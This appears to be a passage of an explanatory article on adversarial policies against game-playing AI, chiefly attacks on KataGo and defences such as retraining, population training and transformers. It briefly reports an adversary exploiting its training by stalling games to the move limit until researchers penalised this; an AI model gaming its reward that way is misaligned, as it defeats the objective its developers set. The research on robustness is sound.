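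The researchers also gave several newer language models Solly's own action probabilities at each decision. Following these probabilities exactly would have led to an even match. Some models instead used them as a starting point for their own reasoning and made a profit against Solly, without any training against it.

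## Experiments with defences

The natural defence against an adversarial policy is to train the victim against it. The victim usually learns quickly to beat that adversary, but then loses to a newly trained one. A defence is therefore useful only if it makes the next successful attack harder to find.

### Retraining the robots

Gleave and colleagues retrained two copies of the runner from You Shall Not Pass. One played only against the adversary that had beaten it, while the other played against either that adversary or the ordinary blocker, chosen at random for each game. The adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10% against both copies.

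Both retrained copies of the runner also got worse at the ordinary game. The copy retrained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. The copy retrained against a mix of opponents lost 57% of its games to that blocker, up from 48% before retraining. The original runner may have relied on cues that help against a normal opponent but that an adversary can easily manipulate.

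Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the two retrained runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first adversary had, and they also beat the original runner. They won by tripping their opponents. Retraining therefore seems to have stopped the runners from being confused by the sight of an adversary, but they still lost most of their games.

A test that skips this last step can make a defence look much better than it is. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, point out that Guo and colleagues retrained victims in a similar way but tested them only against adversaries trained on the original victims.

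### A rule and some examples for KataGo

In Go, the rule against early passing stopped the pass-adversary completely and weakened KataGo only slightly in ordinary play. When Wang and colleagues played the patched program against the unpatched one, the patched version won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 of 1,000 at 2,048 visits.

A rule works here because a programmer can specify the mistake exactly. Rings are harder to cover with a rule because a ring's safety depends on its liberties and the surrounding stones.

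From mid-December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of the program's self-play games from hand-written positions in which a ring attack was under way. They later added positions that online players had found, and the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023, the original cyclic-adversary won none of its 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits.

Wang and colleagues then retrained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against networks that had learned from these positions. It won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing rings, in a slightly different way. Its win rate at 4,096 visits was about half the original attack's, so the defence had some effect. Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might make KataGo take too much compute to exploit.

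### What a robust program would have to do

Tseng and colleagues tested several stronger defences, and began by defining robustness in three ways.

Their definition of *human robustness* uses a hypothetical all-knowing observer who can hand the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill at any point. The program is human-robust if there is no point at which that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do much better. The observer picks the moment, so the person doesn't have to know when the program is about to fail. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits. For example, some beginners hurry to capture stones that can't escape, which may spoil a ring attack by accident.

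*Training-compute robustness* is the least compute that an attacker needs to train a successful adversary. For a victim $\pi_\nu$ and a tolerated share of losses $1-p$, it is

$$C_p(\pi_\nu) = \min\big\{\, \text{compute to train } \pi_\alpha \;:\; \Pr(\pi_\alpha \text{ beats } \pi_\nu) \ge 1 - p \,\big\}$$

where the adversary may use no more compute per move than the victim. An experiment can only put an upper limit on this figure, because a cheaper attack may exist. For a 50% win rate, the victim's own training cost is also an upper limit, since anyone who repeated the training would have an equal player. An attacker with white-box access can simply copy the weights, so for that attacker the figure is zero.

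*Inference-compute robustness* is how quickly the victim's win rate against an adversary rises as the victim searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly the victim improves against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If the victim needs more extra search to overcome the adversary than to overcome the copy, extra search is a poor defence.

### New attacks on KataGo

By December 2023, KataGo had been training on ring positions for a year. Tseng and colleagues wanted to find a different kind of attack on its strongest network, so they started from an early version of the cyclic-adversary, saved before it had learned to capture rings.

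The result was the gift attack, in which KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo would normally capture one back, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier board position. The adversary arranges the board so that capturing the two stones also saves a group that was effectively dead. KataGo would have no reason to offer the stones even if the rules allowed the recapture, and its network's input marks the moves forbidden by the rule against repetition.

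*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes one such game. By move 24, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 98%. It first offers two stones at move 206, which does no harm, and it keeps making similar offers. At move 263 the adversary makes an eye at the top of the board, so one more offer there would save the adversary's group. KataGo makes that offer at move 344. It still seems to be ahead, but at move 366 it repeats the mistake on the left side, and the adversary wins by 10.5 points.

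The gift-adversary won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, after training with 6% as much compute as the network. Tseng and colleagues estimate that this network is already superhuman at 64 visits. The adversary's win rate drops sharply when the network searches with more than 1,024 visits.

The compute figure does not include the considerable supervision that training required. Partway through, the adversary began prolonging games to the move limit, where the training program scored the unfinished board. The researchers started counting these games as losses, which cut the share of games reaching the limit from 59% to 22%. They then penalized such games more heavily than any ordinary loss, and the adversary stopped stalling.

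Ring attacks also still worked, and remained more effective against search. A retrained ring adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The adversary built almost the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's extra training left fewer versions of the attack that worked reliably.

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training data. Against the May 2024 network, the ring adversary's win rate fell to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift-adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring adversary, which builds larger rings. It won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. They stopped training while its win rate was still rising, because training against a victim that searched so much had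 come to require a lot of compute.

This last adversary took only 293 GPU-days of extra training, starting from the one that had beaten the May 2023 network. The attack on the December 2023 network started from the same adversary and took 1,098 GPU-days. The adversary with less training was still the stronger of the two against the December 2023 network, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues guess that the longer run happened to settle on a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve. The compute used in a single training run is therefore a poor estimate of the minimum an attack would need.

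### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer can devote only a small part of the program's training to unusual positions, because users mainly want a strong player. Tseng and colleagues were willing to give up more of the program's strength in ordinary games. They started with the undefended 2022 network and, for nine rounds, alternated between retraining it against the latest adversary and retraining the adversary against the new network.

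In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. In trial runs, a much larger share of adversary data often made the victim considerably weaker at ordinary Go, while a smaller share slowed its progress against the adversary. The final victim lost 66% of its games against the original network when both used 4,096 visits, but it was still far stronger than any human.

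Each victim soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on, and it stayed resistant to earlier ones. Its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though these adversaries play terribly by normal standards.

In rounds five, six and eight, the new adversaries did badly against their victims at 16 visits or more. The ninth adversary, which trained for longer than most of the others, beat all the earlier victims too, even at 4,096 visits. The earlier adversaries therefore probably did badly because their training had got stuck, not because the defence had worked. Against the final victim, the ninth adversary won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had never trained against more than 512 visits.

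All nine adversaries captured rings, which varied in size, position and the shape of the stones inside. A person who could defend against one version could almost certainly defend against them all, but the victims had to learn the variations largely one by one.

The ninth adversary trained against every intermediate version of the victim, which an outside attacker would probably not have. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries with access only to the victim's final version. They named one after *atari*, the Go term for a threat to capture on the next move, because it leaves many of its own stones open to capture. It gets the victim to build a ring held together by "bamboo joints", in which two pairs of stones face each other across a narrow gap. These joints are normally secure because if the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, their owner can still connect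 through the second. Finally, the adversary threatens to cut one of the joints, and the victim connects it. This uses up liberties that the ring needed, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move.

The atari-adversary won 81% of games against the final victim at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The other new adversary, which begins by passing several times, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. When this adversary plays Black, the victim could pass as well and win immediately on White's 6.5 extra points, but one of KataGo's settings prevents this.

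These adversaries use 600 visits to their victims' 512, but searching more isn't the main reason they win. With only 64 visits, the gift-adversary and the two adversaries trained on the final victim still won between 55% and 91% of games against victims using 512. With no search at all, they won between 13% and 29%.

Nine rounds of retraining and 4,096 visits held up fairly well against an attacker without the intermediate versions. The atari-adversary had stopped improving after 1,401 GPU-days. More training might have helped, since the ninth adversary shows that an attack that worked against deep search still existed, and the original cyclic-adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found one.

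### Replacing the convolutional network

KataGo's creator had suspected that convolution, which combines information only from neighbouring points, contributed to the vulnerability. In a vision transformer, every part of the board can exchange information with every other part within one layer. Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer by self-play, using the equivalent of 563 GPU-days. They estimate that it plays just below the best human level at 32,768 visits and above that level at 65,536.

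After 409 GPU-days of retraining, the ring adversary won 78% of its games against the transformer at 65,536 visits, which rules out convolution as the cause of the vulnerability. The researchers also trained a convolutional network with the same self-play settings, and the adversary trained on the transformer also beat it. Both networks became easier to exploit as they grew stronger at ordinary Go. This happened at a somewhat higher playing strength for the transformer, so it may be slightly more robust.

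The transformer also misjudged a ring on an 11-by-11 board, so its errors were not limited to large rings that sixteen layers might be too few to judge. At 512 visits, it gave White an average 80% chance of winning a position that Black should win. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate dropped to 1.7%. At 2,048 visits, the transformer judged the original position correctly, so more search could correct the error in this simple case.

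Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would help. They also mention ResTNet, another team's hybrid of a transformer and a convolutional network, which handled a set of ring positions better than a purely convolutional network but was still vulnerable. They now suspect that the vulnerability comes from self-play itself.

### The price of an attack

The table compares attacks on defended programs with the original ring attack. The adversary always uses 600 visits. Its compute includes the training of any earlier adversary it started from. Tseng and colleagues put the original attack at 10% of KataGo's training compute, rather than 14%, because their estimate of KataGo's training compute is higher.

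| Victim | Attack | Access | Attacker's compute as a share of the victim's | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, undefended | Original ring | Gray-box | 10% | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, June 2022, undefended | Original ring | Gray-box | 10% | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring | Gray-box | 13% | 4,096 | 47% |
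| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | Gift | Gray-box | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring | Gray-box | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring | Gray-box | 13% | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on ring and gift positions | Larger ring | Gray-box | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on ring and gift positions | Larger ring | Gray-box | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
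| Nine rounds of retraining | Ninth adversary | Gray-box, including all earlier versions | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Ninth adversary | Gray-box, including all earlier versions | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Atari | Gray-box, final version only | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Atari | Gray-box, final version only | 5% | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Stalling | Gray-box, final version only | 9% | 512 | 91% |
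| Nine rounds of retraining | Stalling | Gray-box, final version only | 9% | 4,096 | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | Gray-box | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

The transformer's 467% reflects how short its own training was and doesn't show that it was hard to attack. Training the original ring adversary alone took about four times as much compute as training the transformer. For the same reason, a developer who uses more compute for ordinary training lowers the percentage in this column without making an attack any easier.

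*Beyond the Board*, a summary by the researchers' organisation, concludes that the new attacks needed more compute than an attack on undefended KataGo. This is fair for victims that search deeply, but at low visits the nine rounds of retraining didn't delay the attacker. After 500 GPU-days, the atari-adversary was winning more than 60% of its games at 256 visits, sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit the undefended network.

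An attacker who already has a working adversary may need much less compute than the figures in the table. The attack on the May 2024 network took 293 GPU-days of extra training, or 0.7% of the compute used to train that network. This would take about three days if the work divided evenly among 100 GPUs.

Defending against known attacks also takes little compute. Over the nine rounds, retraining the victims took 282 GPU-days, while training the adversaries took 5,114, or 18 times as much. But a developer who wants to find attacks before anyone else has to train both, and needs to find every important attack, whereas an attacker needs only one. Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage. They suggest looking for ways to generate many varied attacks with less compute, since training against a large enough collection might eventually make a Go program robust.

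Several thousand GPU-days are probably enough to deter a hobbyist, but not a well-funded organisation, which has to pay for them only once.

None of the defences makes a program nearly as robust as a human player. An amateur can stop the attacks almost every time by capturing the small group inside the ring, by not giving two stones away, or by not filling the ring's last liberty. More search works well against the gift and atari attacks but helps little against the strongest adversaries, which are harder for the defended programs to beat than copies of themselves.

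### Training against a population

An agent that trains against many different opponents may have fewer blind spots than one that trains against itself. Czempin and Gleave tested this in two small games, with a population of $n$ opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. Every opponent trained for as long as the agent, so the total training was $n + 1$ times that of the agent alone.

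In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam of light. Agents trained by self-play for 25 million timesteps were vulnerable to adversaries that had trained, on average, for fewer than 15 million. When agents trained against a population of 80 opponents instead, an adversary needed almost twice as long to outscore them.

The attacker therefore needed nearly twice as much training as before, while the defender needed 81 times as much. As a share of the defender's training, the attacker's fell from roughly 60% to 1.5%. Czempin and Gleave think the defender's extra training is often tolerable, because a developer usually has more compute than an attacker, and further self-play does little for an agent that has stopped improving.

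The benefit of population training also shrank when adversaries trained for longer. Adversaries trained for up to 50 million timesteps eventually beat the population-trained agents on average. Against the self-play agents, their average results got worse after about 20 million timesteps, probably because the adversaries' training was unstable. Some self-play agents were also hard to exploit from the start, so the comparison between the two methods is noisy.

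In the other game, Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the other has to infer it from the first player's movements. The ordinary attack failed. Czempin and Gleave then let each player send signals that affected neither score nor movement and that a perfect player would ignore. The attack succeeded when there were 50 or more possible signals and failed when there were fewer than 25. This supports the idea that an agent is easier to confuse when its opponent controls more of its input. It is better evidence than the comparison between ants and humanoids because the rest of the game stays the same.

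With 50 signals, training against just two opponents made the agent much more robust, and larger populations of up to 16 added little. An adversary now needed at least as much training as its victim to gain an advantage. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the population size needed depends on how many broad strategies a game offers, in which case Go might require a very large population.

Training against a population can also help an agent stay competent against ordinary opponents. Czempin and Gleave describe a driving defence by Kuutti and colleagues, who trained a car's policy against several adversarial cars at once and penalised it for moving too far from its original behaviour. The adversaries counted only if they caused collisions that the victim could have prevented.

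More elaborate methods choose the opponents deliberately. Policy-space response oracles (Lanctot et al., 2017) trains an approximate best response to a mixture of policies. AlphaStar trained in a league that included exploiters. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a later related method, MAESTRO, which chooses opponents and environments together so that an agent also meets each opponent in the environments where that opponent is most difficult.

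Tseng and colleagues suggest that policy-space response oracles might automatically discover strategies like the ring attack and train agents to resist them, but they did not test this. The Street Fighter results are discouraging for league training, but those agents were not superhuman, so the results may not apply to Go.

### Changing, mixing and rationing the policy

Because a frozen victim is easier to attack, a developer might update it regularly instead. Ordinary training made KataGo's public releases stronger but did not remove their weakness to the ring adversary. The adversary was trained for the December 2023 network but also beat the other networks of the same design, and its win rate fell only when the developer added the adversary's positions to the training data.

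While training that adversary, Tseng and colleagues repeatedly replaced its victim with the latest KataGo release over several months, and the adversary still found an attack. Updating the victim may be more effective against a specialised attack. The gift-adversary seems to depend on the exact network it trained against, even though KataGo's developer found that older networks also misjudge gift positions.

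Tseng and colleagues propose updating the victim while an attacker is still learning to exploit it, but they do not test this defence. The attacker would have to find and use a weakness before the next update, and the developer would need to check each update for new faults.

Another option is to keep several frozen policies and choose one at random for each game. This barely helped the football kicker that switched between two policies. The Go results suggest that mixing could help in some cases. If a server chose between the December 2023 and May 2024 networks with equal odds, the ring adversary trained for the December network would win an average of 34% of games at 4,096 visits (65% against one network and 3% against the other). But the larger-ring adversary beats both networks fairly often, and would win about 46% on average even at 65,536 visits. Mixing helps only if the policies have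 different weaknesses, and two releases of the same program may largely share theirs.

A developer who keeps the program on its own servers can also limit how often anyone uses it. Czempin and Gleave suggest this as a way to make population training more useful as a defence, though they don't test it. At 1,000 games a day, the games used to train the original ring adversary would have taken more than two and a half years to play. An attacker could get around the limit by using many accounts, or by transferring an attack trained against a similar public program.

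Showing users only the program's moves would take away gray-box access as well. During a game, roughly half of the adversary's 600 visits per move query the victim's network, which makes about 45,000 queries over 150 moves. Without them, an adversary could still play without search, and the three adversaries tested this way won some of their games. But they had used gray-box access throughout their training, so this doesn't show how well an attacker could do without ever having had it.

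### KataGo after May 2024

The May 2024 network is the latest KataGo network with a known adversarial test. Tseng and colleagues did not test a larger design that KataGo began releasing the same month, because they would have had to change their software to support it. The KataGo project has since announced several stronger networks, including a much larger one in April 2026 that it now also uses for self-play. There are no adversarial tests of these networks on the project's site.

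The site publishes strength ratings based on about two million games between KataGo networks. It varies the pairings to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but none of the networks is trying to build a ring, so the ratings can't show whether the newer ones are harder to exploit.
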